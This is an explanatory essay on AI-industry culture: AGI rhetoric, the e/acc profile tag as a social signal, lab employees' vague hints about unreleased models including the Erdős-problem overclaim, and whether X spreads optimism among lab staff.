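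Will Douglas Heaven, a journalist who has covered AI for more than a decade, compares AGI to a conspiracy theory in *Are you feeling it?*. He quotes the ethicist Shannon Vallor, who points out that computers and the internet existed when people promoted them as the future, while AGI does not. The anthropologist of religion Jeremy Cohen also told him that popular ideas of AGI contain "forms of magical thinking," a remark that HOLO's *AGI Hype Mirrors Conspiracy Thinking, Experts Argue* (2025) reproduces. An insider, the researcher who had asked about the bunker, told Hao that Sutskever belonged to a group who believed that AGI would bring about "literally, a rapture."

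These critics claim that people talk about AGI in religious terms and, more damagingly, that they believe in it without good reason. The talk does often sound religious, as Brockman's "spiritual concept" shows. But sports crowds and sales teams chant too, and their chanting doesn't show that they lack evidence for what they believe. Journalists also use religious language for people who warn about AI. AP News' *AI Apocalypse?* (2025) likens Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel Prize winner who left Google and began speaking about the dangers, to "a modern-day prophet."

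Here the record since 2023 supports the believers. In *Import AI 458*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2026) lists some of the milestones. AI passed the bar exam in March 2023, reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2024 and gold a year later, and helped write new mathematical proofs in 2025. Clark writes that he feels "a sense of vertigo" when he looks at a graph of AI scores on more than 40 benchmarks. His company profits from such gains and he chose the milestones himself, but anyone can check them. They have made Vallor's contrast with the internet much weaker.

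The gains support the belief that very capable AI was near and, increasingly, that its effects will be large. They don't show whether those effects will be good. The critics are also still right that "AGI" is a vague term. Altman can say we have already passed it while Hassabis expects to wait another decade, and no test result will prove either of them wrong. The employees who chanted in 2022 deserve only part of the credit, because their chant included no prediction or date.

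The AI researcher Zhengdong Wang used to think AGI would not arrive in his lifetime. He now thinks it will, for reasons that look much less like faith. For five years he tested AI models on problems he knew well enough to notice if they cheated, and his predictions kept proving wrong, according to jdahl in *AI's Reluctant Believer*. Wang worries that people will misuse AGI, and worries even more that it will concentrate power and deprive people of their liberty.

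## The e/acc label in profiles and what it signals

Supporters of effective accelerationism add "e/acc" to their biography or display name on X. The label stays with everything they post, unlike a slogan such as "feel the AGI," which passes through a feed in a day. X shows the display name above each post, and Beff Jezos's read "Beff Jezos — e/acc."

Jezos announced effective accelerationism in May 2022 as a product of the "tech Twitter schizosphere." The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back* reports that several users responded by asking, with an expletive, what it was. By September 2023 the tag had begun "popping up in user profiles," according to The Irish Times' *Tech titans push for their utopia but at what cost* (2023). Jezos and another founder, Bayeslord, also hosted live audio conversations on Twitter. Their audience grew from fewer than ten people at first to as many as 10,000 by December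 2023, The Free Press reported.

### Investors and lab staff

The best-known people to adopt the tag were investors. Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, and Garry Tan, who runs the start-up incubator Y Combinator, both added it to their profiles in 2023. Forbes reported that "several dozen" other prominent Silicon Valley figures had begun to align themselves with the movement, though some may not have used the tag. Andreessen and Tan do not work at AI labs. They invest in start-ups, which usually benefit from light regulation, so the label may reflect their business interests as well as their philosophy. Tan had also invested in Extropic, the start-up run by Guillaume Verdon, the man behind the Jezos account.

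There is much less evidence about lab staff. The Free Press credits the e/acc logo, an exponential curve, to Will DePue, an OpenAI employee. It does not say when he designed it, so he may have done it before joining the company. Designing a logo takes more effort than typing a tag, but he may have done it for friends or for fun.

The other case is Altman, who wrote "you cannot outaccelerate me" in 2022. *The Automation Race*, Roose's December 2023 New York Times column, describes this as a joking reply to a post by Jezos, and Forbes also writes that the two "jokingly sparred." The Free Press quotes the same words as a sign that Altman "reveled" in the changes AI was bringing. Both readings are plausible, since Altman ran a company that was building what Jezos mostly posted about, which made the joke also a boast. But, as The Free Press notes, he "does not call himself e/acc."

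The Free Press also quoted an unnamed source who said that almost all of the 770 OpenAI employees who threatened to quit unless Altman returned were "of the e/acc mindset." Justin Murphy, a writer who calls himself an accelerationist, added that Altman had been "pretty aggressive" in filtering out people not aligned with him. But employees could have signed the threat out of loyalty to Altman, or to protect their jobs and valuable shares, without having any view on how fast AI should advance. Neither The Free Press nor Roose names a lab employee who used the label.

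### Why people wear it

In a 2023 audio conversation that Roose quotes, Verdon said that friends of his who worked on powerful technologies were getting depressed because "the whole system tells them that they are bad." He wanted to "make an ideology where the engineers and builders are heroes." He also ranks builders above politicians. In remarks that Fortune (2023) reported, he contrasted Elon Musk and Jeff Bezos with politicians, who he said win elections because they "speak the best on TV" and not because they have a record of spending taxpayers' money well. Dan Hendrycks's unflattering theory, that e/acc comforts well-paid researchers by presenting them as heroes, is therefore close to Verdon's own account, though the two disagree about whether the engineers deserve the comfort.

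Verdon also told Forbes that anyone who wants to create an ideology in the age of social media has to design it to go viral. A profile tag suits this because everyone who copies it shows it to their followers.

In *E/acc rising*, Santiago Cortés treats the tag as a matter of identity more than doctrine. Ruby Justice Thelot, who teaches design and media theory, compares it to naming your college in your bio. People are proud of what they do and want to belong to "a larger positive movement," and e/acc also gives them a common enemy. Daniel Bashir, an engineer and an editor at the AI publication The Gradient, noticed that the people who felt closest to the movement tied their identities to being "builders" or founders. Many of the tagged profiles belonged to ordinary users, and Santiago Cortés suspects they hoped to group themselves with people like Andreessen and Tan.

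Other supporters had reasons that barely involved AI. Augustus Doricko, the 23-year-old founder of a cloud-seeding company, told The Free Press that e/acc was his generation's revolt against a "death cult" of apocalyptic thinking, including about the climate. Chris Prucha, a co-founder of the software company Notion, saw e/acc's "first physical manifestation" in GrowSF, a San Francisco group that campaigns for more housing and a well-funded police department. The writer and founder Antonio García Martínez welcomed e/acc as a return to the Silicon Valley he had joined in 2008, and accused the biggest technology companies of using AI safety as an excuse to keep start-ups from competing.

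García Martínez's complaint makes the tag awkward for a lab employee. According to Roose, e/acc supporters want companies to release AI software openly instead of leaving it under the control of big corporations. An OpenAI engineer with the tag in their profile is therefore promoting a movement in which many members want OpenAI to release its main product openly.

### Objections to the label

Peter Park, an AI researcher at MIT who also directs a safety advocacy group, told Roose that e/acc is "a dangerous unaccountable ideology inspired by replacing humanity with AI." His charge has some basis, since the founders look forward in their manifesto to "unthinkable next-generation lifeforms." Supporters such as Prucha can fairly reply that they want apartments and have no wish to replace humanity. That answers the charge against Prucha, but a large following gives a movement influence whatever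 its members' reasons for joining. In December 2023, Gina Raimondo, then the US commerce secretary, told a defense conference that the country could not embrace "effective acceleration" with AI because it was too dangerous. Roose writes that the e/acc crowd took such warnings as proof that they had "trolled the right people."

The blog post *e/acc towards what?* calls the tag a "gang sign" that men in tech display because it makes them feel young. The post says it isn't arguing for less acceleration, but asks where e/acc supporters want to go. They usually answer that the market will decide. Markets are good at finding what individual customers will pay for, but much worse at supplying protection from shared dangers, because people who refuse to pay for it are protected anyway.

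Bashir's doubt is milder. He grants that labels may help sort opinions that cluster together, but thinks people can "just have opinions on things" without naming themselves after them. E/acc had split into at least seven sub-labels by late 2023. One Twitter user mocked such labels as "pronouns for tech people." Santiago Cortés thinks the terms are mostly new names for an old faith in capitalism and progress.

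### Cheap and costly signals

Economists and biologists call a signal costly when people who lack the quality it is meant to show would find it too hard to fake. A physics degree, unlike a T-shirt with an equation on it, is a costly signal of knowing physics. The e/acc tag takes seconds to add or remove, so it is weak evidence of what someone believes. Jacob Coxon gave up a job at one of the leading labs when he resigned from Anthropic over safety in September 2026, which is much better evidence that he meant what he said.

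The tag can still hurt its wearer socially, depending on who sees it. An Anthropic researcher who wore it would probably irritate colleagues who joined the company because they fear an AI catastrophe, so a reader could reasonably take it as sincere, or at least as a deliberate provocation. A founder hoping for money from Tan, by contrast, has an incentive to display it. During the crisis over Altman's firing, Jezos urged his followers to make sure their boards were "e/acc-friendly rather than EA-inclined" (EA is effective altruism), according to Lichtenberg (2023), in *Billionaire ‘techno-optimist’ Marc Andreessen is tweeting up a storm about Sam Altman*. Anyone who wanted a seat on such a board had a good reason to display the tag, whether or not they believed in it.

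Irony makes the tag even harder to interpret. The name is a pun, and Jezos announced it in a half-joking style. When Forbes identified him as Verdon, he described himself as "just a gentle Canadian" and said the Jezos persona's intensity "is what gets algorithmically amplified." If the founder exaggerates to get more reach, his followers may too. Someone may also add the tag as a joke and come to mean it, or lose interest and not bother to remove it for years.

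### What researchers have learned from Twitter biographies

E/acc supporters were following a widespread custom when they put a cause in their profiles. *Building the Ipseome* (2026) describes a collection of Twitter bios from 2012 to 2023, drawn from a random 1% sample of all tweets. Over that period, users' self-descriptions became more political in 30 of the 32 countries with enough data.

*Do Violent Protests Affect Expressions of Party Identity?* (Eady, Hjorth and Dinesen, 2022) tested how events affect such labels. The study used daily records of the biographies of 3.4 million US Twitter users from June 2020 to mid-March 2021. All the users had tweeted in the past year and followed at least one major news outlet. About 117,000 showed a partisan label at some point, such as "Democrat" or "MAGA," and they were split roughly equally between the two parties.

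In the three weeks after the attack on the US Capitol on January 6, 2021, 7% of the Republican users removed their partisan terms, compared with 1% of the Democratic users. About 0.5% of each group had done so in the three weeks before the attack. The researchers also compared the daily change among Republicans with the daily change among Democrats, to cancel out anything that led both groups to drop their labels. By this measure, the attack caused about 4% of the Republican users to drop the label within a week and a half. Of the people who removed their labels in the first week, only 6% had restored one by the middle of March.

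Eady and colleagues also checked whether the labels matched what people wrote. In 16.5 million tweets from a random subsample, users who called themselves Republicans or Democrats wrote less negatively about their own party than about the other, so the labels do reflect opinion on average. But the researchers could not tell whether people who removed the labels had lost faith in the party or had only become embarrassed to be publicly associated with it.

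The e/acc tag is probably a weaker guide to opinion than a party label, because people are more likely to use it as a joke. A missing label is also weak evidence of what someone thinks. Only about 3.5% of the news-following Americans in the study showed a partisan term at any time in more than nine months, yet far more than 3.5% must have preferred one party.

### A worked example

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100 of a lab's 1,000 employees hold e/acc views. If 20% of those 100 show the tag, and 2% of the other 900 show it for reasons such as friendship, fashion or mischief, the lab has 20 tagged believers and 18 tagged nonbelievers. The probability that a tagged employee holds e/acc views is then 20 ÷ (20 + 18), or about 53%, compared with 10% for employees overall.

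Now suppose the tag becomes a popular joke and 6% of the nonbelievers wear it. The wearers are then 54 nonbelievers and the same 20 believers, so the probability that a wearer is a believer falls to 20 ÷ 74, or 27%. Because nonbelievers outnumber believers nine to one at this lab, even a small change in the share of them who wear the tag has a large effect on this probability. Interpreting a tag therefore requires knowing how common the joke is, and an outsider will rarely know that.

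It is even harder to infer an employee's views when the tag is missing. In the first version of the example, 80 of the 962 people without the tag hold e/acc views. Its absence lowers the estimate only from 10% to 8%, because most people who hold those views don't display the tag.

The same arithmetic can be used to test the claim in The Free Press that almost all of the 770 employees shared the e/acc mindset. If 90% of them did, and a fifth of those used the tag, about 140 OpenAI employees would have had it in their profiles, few enough for anyone to count in an afternoon. A much smaller number would have meant either that the source was wrong or that OpenAI employees who shared the mindset were unusually reluctant to display the label.

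### The label in 2026

By 2026 the tag seemed to have gone out of fashion. *The slow death of the accelerationist*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, puts the movement's peak in the summer of 2024, when founders, investors and attention-seekers were adding "e/acc" to their profiles. It describes the movement in 2026 as "for the most part, dead," with little or no mention of it on X or popular technology podcasts. This is one writer's impression, not based on a count of profiles. An e-flux article (2025) had called rumors of accelerationism's demise exaggerated, but it was about the broader and older philosophy, which can survive without the tag.

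The LessWrong essay argues that e/acc faded because AI became ordinary. Believing in AI no longer set people apart once everyone agreed that the technology mattered. The essay also describes a darker public mood, in which students dread the job market and programmers worry that AI has removed their advantage. A commenter on the essay thinks instead that e/acc was never much more than a demand for an unregulated technology sector, and that it faded because that demand was met.

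Former e/acc supporters may hold the same views as before if they dropped the tag because it had become redundant or because AI's growing unpopularity had made it embarrassing. In the second case, they may prefer not to advertise their views, as some of the Republicans in the Twitter study may have done. Accelerationism itself would have declined only if supporters had lost faith in it, and a count of profiles could not distinguish that from the other two explanations. The commenter's claim of victory looks premature in any case. In July 2026, 235 companies, including Nvidia and Amazon, signed an open letter defending open-weight models, whose files anyone can download. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, interprets the letter as an attempt to prevent a government ban or limits on such models.

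Another tag, d/acc, competes for the same supporters. Vitalik Buterin, the founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed the idea in an essay in late 2023. The "d" stands for "defensive" or "decentralized," among other words. Buterin also wants to accelerate technology, but selectively, so that people do not lose control of AI or let a few companies or governments monopolize it. 80,000 Hours, which interviewed Buterin, reported that the start-up incubator Entrepreneur First had created a program for defensive acceleration.

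Buterin and Verdon debated d/acc and e/acc in 2026 on *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos*, a podcast from a16z crypto, the cryptocurrency arm of Andreessen's firm. a16z crypto summarized e/acc as "go faster, progress is the only path forward" and d/acc as accelerating carefully "or risk losing control." The two tags differ by one letter, so a reader skimming a profile could easily mistake a person who worries about losing control of AI for one who does not.

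People who want AI to go faster no longer agree on what that requires. Open AI models are a favorite cause of e/acc supporters, who celebrated their movement at a 2023 San Francisco party called "Keep AI Open." But on July 17, 2026, Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, wrote on X that open-weight models are "inherently decelerationist," meaning they would slow AI down, and that he was continually surprised to see "so-called 'accelerationists'" excited about them.

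His argument is economic. A lab spends billions training a leading model and expects to recover the money by charging for access. If a competitor soon gives away a model that is nearly as good, customers have less reason to pay, and investors less reason to fund the next, more expensive training run. According to cloudmagazin (2026), Ball distinguishes how fast people adopt AI from how fast the best models improve. He thinks open models help adoption about as much as closed ones do, but slow the improvement of the best models.

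Ball wrote this on the day the Chinese company Moonshot AI unveiled Kimi K3, an enormous model whose weights it planned to release by July 27. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* reports that he also warned of "full AI communism" in a world dominated by open-weight models, and called that future "a dystopian hellscape." Yet within three days Moonshot had to stop accepting new subscriptions because demand exceeded its computing capacity. Customers will evidently pay for a model that its developer has promised to give away, probably because few of them could run one that large themselves. This weakens Ball's argument but doesn't refute it, because rival companies can host the model once the weights are out and take part of Moonshot's revenue. He would be wrong if customers kept paying well for even a small lead in quality.

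Ball's employer sells access to closed models and stands to lose if open ones catch up. Interconnects' *Kimi K3* points out that many people who guide the discussion of AI have an incentive to play down the best open models, though it describes Ball as personally supportive of them. His post was not OpenAI policy, and the company later signed the open letter defending open-weight models, which was dated July 24, a week after he wrote. An OpenAI employee who still had e/acc in their profile that summer could have sided with either Ball or the letter and claimed to be the real accelerationist.

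## Posts that hint at unreleased advances

Many readers on X want to know what AI labs have built but not yet released. Lab employees sometimes feed this curiosity with posts that hint at an unreleased advance without giving details that anyone could check. X users call this "vagueposting."

Most hints are mild. Atty Eleti, who works on voice products at OpenAI, wrote that he was "so excited for what comes next" and asked what people would want from a new "omni" model, one that handles text, images, audio and video together. Brandon McKinzie, an OpenAI researcher, replied that such a model "sounds like a great idea." In *OpenAI employees hint at a new omni model*, The Decoder took the posts as a sign that the company was developing one, though neither man had said so.

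A leak, unlike a hint, contains a specific fact that the company has not agreed to publish, such as a release date. In an announcement, the company says openly what it has done, and readers can hold it to that. A joke isn't a serious claim, but strangers often can't tell one from a hint.

### Why hints work

Lab employees use systems that outsiders cannot test. *OpenAI and Anthropic Employees Are Reportedly Clashing With Company Leaders* (Wright, 2026) summarizes an Axios investigation based on more than two dozen interviews. The investigation found that employees at both companies worried their internal systems were becoming too powerful ever to release safely. Confidentiality rules stop employees from describing such systems, but their posts can still show that they are excited or frightened.

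A vague post also carries little risk for its author, because nobody can prove it wrong. "Something big is coming" has no date and no definition of "big." If the next release disappoints people, the author can claim to have meant a later one.

In August 2024 Altman posted a photograph of strawberries growing in planters, captioned "i love summer in the garden." The post didn't mention a model, so it would not have been false if none existed. VentureBeat reported that his followers were giddy, because "Strawberry" was the rumored code name of a new OpenAI model. OpenAI released the model a month later as o1, which reasons through a problem at length before it answers.

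Other accounts then spread the hint. Axios' *We're waiting for AI models like they're Taylor Swift albums* (2026) describes a typical chain of rumor. It might start with a post by "leo," a leaker with more than 34,000 followers, which "Chubby," an account with more than 130,000, then repeats. A well-known writer, investor or chief executive adds a guess, and theories soon fill the feed. In August 2026 an OpenAI employee's post about Codex, the company's coding tool, set off speculation that the Astra model was close, and some people used numerology to try to find the release date. "We all need to touch grass man," one of them replied. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra about two weeks later.

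### "AGI has been achieved internally"

On September 18, 2023, a pseudonymous leaker called Jimmy Apples posted that AGI "has been achieved internally." Many people dismissed this as nonsense, according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *AGI Has Been Achieved Internally*, but about a week later Altman wrote the same sentence in a comment on the Reddit forum r/singularity. OpenAI had just announced that ChatGPT would be able to "see, hear and speak," which made the claim a little easier to believe. The Independent's *ChatGPT boss says he’s created human-level AI, then says he’s ‘just memeing’* reported that Altman then edited his comment to say he was "just memeing."

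Altman was joking about a rumor, but his post attracted attention because he was one of the few people who would know if the rumor was true. Some readers still believed it after he explained himself. Jorterder (2023) called the leaker "a credible insider" in the LessWrong post *Jimmy Apples, source of the rumor that OpenAI has achieved AGI internally*, which other users voted down. A commenter who tried to check the claim could say only that people credited Jimmy Apples with correct predictions in the past.

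The rumor was almost certainly false. Altman wrote sixteen months later that OpenAI had not built AGI, and nothing the company released in between suggested it had been hiding it. The Algorithmic Bridge also judged the sentence untrue in 2023, but admitted that nobody outside the company could be sure.

### Superintelligence in January 2025

The hints of January 2025 were harder to dismiss, because they came from employees who used their own names and did not say they were joking. Stephen McAleer, an OpenAI researcher, wrote that he "kinda" missed doing AI research "back when we didn't know how to create superintelligence." The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Altman tells followers to "chill and cut expectations 100x"* (2025) took this to suggest that the company had at least found a clear path to superintelligence. McAleer's nostalgic remark implied that OpenAI knew how to create it but did not say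 so directly, which left readers no explicit claim to challenge. He may have been joking.

Altman had encouraged the same idea that month, writing on his blog that he was confident OpenAI knew "how to build AGI as we have traditionally understood it." Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous writer on AI, then tried to explain the mood in a post quoted in *Sam Altman tells AI fans to lower their expectations* (Nolan, 2025). He wrote that OpenAI's staff had become "suddenly weirdly, almost euphorically, optimistic on Twitter" because they had watched their models improve so quickly from GPT-4o to o3, the successor to o1. He argued that reasoning models could produce the data needed to train better ones, so each model might help improve the next. He thought OpenAI might be close to having models that could take over AI research.

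Others expressed excitement without giving their reasoning. According to Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of AI hype, one influencer claimed that Altman had called an emergency meeting because AGI was "weeks not years" away. Axios' *Behind the Curtain — Coming soon* (January 19, 2025) reported that people building the leading models expected one company, possibly OpenAI, to announce "Ph.D.-level super-agents" within weeks. It also reported that several OpenAI employees had been telling friends they were "both jazzed and spooked" by recent progress.

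OpenAI's own people tried to calm the excitement. On January 17, Noam Brown, one of its leading researchers on reasoning, complained of "lots of vague AI hype" and wrote that OpenAI had not yet achieved superintelligence and many research problems remained unsolved. "Twitter hype is out of control again," Altman wrote on January 20. "We are not gonna deploy AGI next month, nor have we built it." He promised "some very cool stuff" but told people to cut their expectations "100x."

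Marcus saw this as Altman walking back his own hint. Altman had not strictly contradicted himself, since he could know how to build AGI without having built it, but he had helped create the expectations he was now telling people to lower.

OpenAI did not release AGI the next month. The talk of super-agents was also premature, but only by about a year, since Anthropic's update to Claude Code came at the end of 2025. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, whom Axios quoted in the same article, did better with a plainer forecast that companies would "probably in 2025" have an AI that could write code like a midlevel engineer. He named a year and a task, so anyone could later judge the forecast.

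### Ten Erdős problems

In October 2025 several OpenAI employees made a checkable claim about the Erdős problems, and it was shown to be wrong within a weekend. Paul Erdős was a Hungarian mathematician who posed thousands of problems. The mathematician Thomas Bloom lists them on a website and marks each one roughly as "open" or "solved."

The claim grew as employees repeated it. According to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*, the first post sounded modest. The mathematician Mark Sellke then wrote, accurately, that GPT-5, OpenAI's model at the time, had identified ten problems "listed as open." Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's vice president for science, went further, writing that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems" and that all of them had been open for decades.

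Bloom called Weil's post "a dramatic misrepresentation." He explained that "open" on his site meant only that he did not know of a paper solving the problem, and said GPT-5 had found such papers. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, replied, "This is embarrassing." Weil deleted the post, and OpenAI employees who had spread the claim apologized (Nusca, 2025, *Did OpenAI's latest AI model solve famously difficult math problems?*).

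Much of the confusion came from the phrase "found solutions", which can mean working out an answer or looking one up. Most people who read it beside "previously unsolved" will assume the first. The Decoder criticized Sébastien Bubeck, another OpenAI researcher, for using the phrase even though he knew what GPT-5 had done. Weil's phrase "previously unsolved" was unambiguous and wrong.

Sawhney and Sellke (2025) later described the work carefully in *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5*. They had given GPT-5 each problem the site listed as open and told it to search the internet for a solution anyway. It found published solutions to ten problems and partial progress on ten more. One of the solved problems, number 1043, comes from a 1958 paper, and the solution GPT-5 found was published in 1961, so a problem that Weil described as open for decades had been solved in about three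 years.

The searches were still impressive. Problem 339 comes from a 100-page paper that about 700 later works cite, and a person would need a very long time to find the answer among them. GPT-5 Pro found it on the first attempt from a screenshot. As a graduate student, Mehtaab Sawhney had worked on another Erdős problem that turned out to have a published solution, so he knew how much time such a tool could save. GPT-5 also contributed a new idea on problem 848, which Sawhney and Sellke settled by combining that idea with suggestions from online commenters. Weil could have written an honest and fairly exciting post about these results.

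Some critics also exaggerated. Olson (2025), in *OpenAI’s ‘Breakthrough’ Is a Sobering Reality Check*, wrote that the model had copied answers off the internet and presented them "as its own." But GPT-5 had supplied references to other people's papers, as the researchers had asked, and it was Weil who presented the answers as the model's own.

### The unit distance problem

On May 20, 2026, seven months after Weil's post, OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its models had disproved a conjecture Erdős made in 1946 about the unit distance problem. The problem is to find the maximum number of pairs of points that can lie exactly one unit apart, given a fixed number of points on a flat surface. Three points can form three such pairs, as the corners of an equilateral triangle, but four points can form only five of the six possible pairs. Erdős had proposed a limit on how fast this maximum can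 grow as points are added, and the model found a counterexample.

OpenAI later announced that its model had disproved "a central conjecture," a claim at least as bold as the one in Weil's October post. Outside mathematicians verified the proof. Readers had good reason to be suspicious at first, because Weil's claim had been false.

OpenAI had given several mathematicians early access to the result and published their remarks with it. Ars Technica's *An OpenAI model solved a famous math problem that stumped humans* (2026) quotes Tim Gowers, a Fields Medalist, calling the solution "a milestone in AI mathematics." Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto wrote that it was the first result an AI had produced autonomously that he found "exciting in itself." *OpenAI claims it solved an 80-year-old math problem* (2026) reports that Bloom also wrote in support. His support is especially persuasive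 because he had publicly corrected OpenAI the last time.

Readers could not have told from the tone of the two claims which one was true, but both included details that other people could check. Weil's post referred to a list that Bloom knew better than anyone, so Bloom could refute it at once. The May announcement came with a proof, so mathematicians could confirm it. McAleer's remark about superintelligence included no such details, and nobody can say even now whether it was right.

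OpenAI did this while the model was still internal. A lab can therefore publish evidence of what an unreleased system can do, at least in mathematics, where people can check a proof without access to the system. An employee who is impressed by a model's judgment or conversation has no evidence that is as easy to share.

### Advertising or early notice

Critics regard hints as free advertising that misleads people. A hint draws attention to a company's next product without the company having to promise anything. Axios noted in January 2025 that AI investors have an incentive to present small advances as epic ones, because this raises the value of their companies. Employees who own shares have the same incentive. Marcus wrote that Altman's claim to know how to build AGI gave him "Elizabeth Holmes vibes." Holmes founded the blood-testing company Theranos and was convicted of defrauding its investors.

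Brown's and Altman's corrections fit this criticism less well, since a company that only wanted hype would have left the rumors uncorrected. But a company about to release a product also has reason to lower expectations, because customers who expect AGI will be disappointed by anything less. The corrections are better evidence about Brown's own motives, since he had no obvious need to contradict his colleagues in public.

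Branwen's explanation supports a kinder view, that hints are early signs of real progress. Employees see a new model months before the public does, so if many of them become excited at once, they have probably seen something. The remarks to friends that Axios reported also support this view, because people have less reason to advertise in private. A reader who trusted the euphoric employees in January 2025 would have had a better idea of the next year and a half than one who believed the rival story, that OpenAI and other labs could no longer improve their models much. Six months later, AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. By the summer of 2026, it was solving Erdős problems often enough that Quanta Magazine published *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*.

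The employees were right about the direction of AI progress and roughly right about its speed. Their hints were much less useful on specific questions, such as what a lab had already built or would release next month. Even Weil's false claim pointed toward something AI did soon afterward. That doesn't excuse the claim, because a mathematician who believed him in October 2025 would have been misled about which problems were worth working on.

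### How to count the hits

These are the famous examples, and they are probably not typical. Nobody appears to have published a count of how often insiders' hints came true. Jorterder (2023), in *Investigating the rumors of OpenAI achieving AGI*, proposed that LessWrong users assign probabilities to such rumors and bet on them, but the post drew only one comment.

A researcher could fairly count how often these hints prove accurate by saving every post from a fixed list of lab employees on the day it appears, before anyone can delete embarrassing posts. Two people who don't know what happened next would write down what each hint implies and by what date. They would often find that a hint implies nothing definite, and the share of such posts would also be worth publishing. The researcher would then compare the remaining hints with what the labs released.

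The raw count of correct hints would overstate how much the posters know, because labs release things so often. Suppose a lab releases something notable in 80% of months. If its employees post 50 hints that something is coming within a month, about 40 will come true even if they know nothing about upcoming releases. A score of 42 would therefore be very weak evidence of inside knowledge.

A better test would measure whether hints improve people's forecasts. Suppose a forecaster gives a 60% chance that a lab will release a certain kind of model by the end of March, and raises this to 80% after reading a hint. Statisticians often score a forecast by squaring the gap between the probability and the result, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The forecaster's squared error falls from 0.16 to 0.04 if the model is released by then, but rises from 0.36 to 0.64 if it isn't. Averaging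 these changes over several hundred hints would show whether the hints leave readers better informed or only more excited.

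## Whether the posting culture spreads optimism among staff

The slogans, jokes and hints on X also reach the people who work at AI labs, and might make them more optimistic about AI. This would require that employees read X and care what people write there, that X favors optimistic posts, that employees assume the posts they see reflect what their colleagues think, and that this impression changes what they say or do at work. If each of these four conditions had a 70% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance of all four being true would be only about 24%.

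Former OpenAI staff have described the company's attention to X firsthand. Almost everything else known about whether the posting culture spreads optimism among staff comes from studies of other people, such as Reddit users, college students and academic researchers.

### How closely OpenAI watches X

Calvin French-Owen's *Reflections on OpenAI* (2025) gives an unusually detailed account of working at the company. French-Owen, a start-up founder, joined OpenAI in May 2024, helped launch its coding tool Codex, and published the account in July 2025, three weeks after he left. He wrote that the company "pays a lot of attention to twitter" and that if a post about OpenAI went viral, someone there would probably read and consider it. A friend of his joked that "this company runs on twitter vibes." French-Owen thought this was perhaps not so wrong for a company that sells to consumers, but he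 added that OpenAI also studied plenty of data on how people used its products.

This is good evidence that people at OpenAI read X, but French-Owen was mainly describing how the company learns what the public thinks of it. A product manager who reads complaints about ChatGPT isn't necessarily looking for opinions on whether AGI will turn out well. French-Owen also called his account "my little window" into a big place.

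The messaging service Slack gives OpenAI's staff a better source than social media on what their colleagues think. The company ran entirely on Slack, and French-Owen received about ten emails in his whole time there. Top executives regularly joined in the Slack discussions. But some workspaces were restricted, French-Owen could not tell anyone in detail what he was working on, and he often saw news about OpenAI in the press before the company had announced it internally.

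OpenAI was also growing so fast that many employees hardly knew one another. In French-Owen's first year it grew from just over 1,000 people to more than 3,000, and by the end of that year he had been there longer than about 70% of the staff. Some of the new employees had probably followed OpenAI's best-known posters for years before meeting any of them, so posts on X may have shaped their first idea of what people at the company believed.

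French-Owen's account of safety work at OpenAI would surprise someone who knew the company only from X. He said safety was "actually more of a thing" than readers of critics such as Zvi Mowshowitz might guess, with a large number of people working on it. Most dealt with practical risks, including hate speech, self-harm, biological weapons and prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a text to hijack a model. Fewer worked on theoretical risks, such as an intelligence explosion or AI that seeks power. OpenAI did not publish most of this work, and French-Owen thought it should publish more.

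He also found "no single OpenAI experience." Teams differed in pace and culture, and people who had been there longest were more likely to see the company as a research lab or a nonprofit. An engineer who works on stopping ChatGPT from helping with bioweapons will meet worried colleagues at work, regardless of how optimistic the posts on X are.

There are no published figures on how many lab employees read X. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) has the nearest figures, from a survey of 327 researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the field that produced today's chatbots. Of these, 18% said they routinely posted on Twitter, 58% followed it without posting often, and 21% did not use it for their field. The survey probably overstates Twitter use, since 37% of respondents had heard about the survey there, but readers who seldom posted outnumbered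 regular posters by about three to one.

### What X amplifies

X can spread optimistic posts without favoring optimism itself, but only if readers react to them. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026) examined the code that X published in 2025. For each user, the system gathers about 1,700 posts and ranks them largely by how likely its models predict the user is to like, reply to or repost each one. The published code contains only default settings, which X can change while the system is running, so outsiders cannot tell exactly how much each reaction counts.

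Research on political posts suggests that anger reaches more people than hope. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, recruited 806 Twitter users in February 2023. They compared the first ten posts that Twitter's ranking chose for each user with the ten most recent posts from accounts the user followed. The ranked posts expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations (a measure of how much posts vary), and more sadness and anxiety, by a little under half that amount. They made readers slightly happier, but increased readers' anger by more than twice as much.

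*Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (Morosini, Cen and colleagues, 2026) reached a similar result with AI agents in place of people. In the weeks after the 2024 US election, 1,120 agents browsed X, each acting as a person with a fixed background and political outlook. X's algorithmically ranked "For You" feed showed them more toxic, polarizing, political and right-leaning posts than the chronological "Following" feed.

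Neither team studied posts about AI, but their results give no reason to expect cheerful posts to spread further than alarming ones. Newton (2026) reports in *The AI safety vibe shift* that Jacob Coxon's resignation post had 159 million views within days, so a warning can spread further than most optimistic posts.

X may also help accelerationists by spreading jokes about their opponents. Rathje, Van Bavel and van der Linden (2021), in *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media*, found that people were substantially more likely to share posts about their political opponents, and that mentioning opponents predicted sharing much better than emotional language did. If the same is true of AI, a joke about "doomers" will be shared more than a hopeful post about curing cancer. Employees would then see plenty of accelerationist posts, but would learn more about whom to laugh at than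 about why to be hopeful. People who fear AI can mock accelerationists just as easily.

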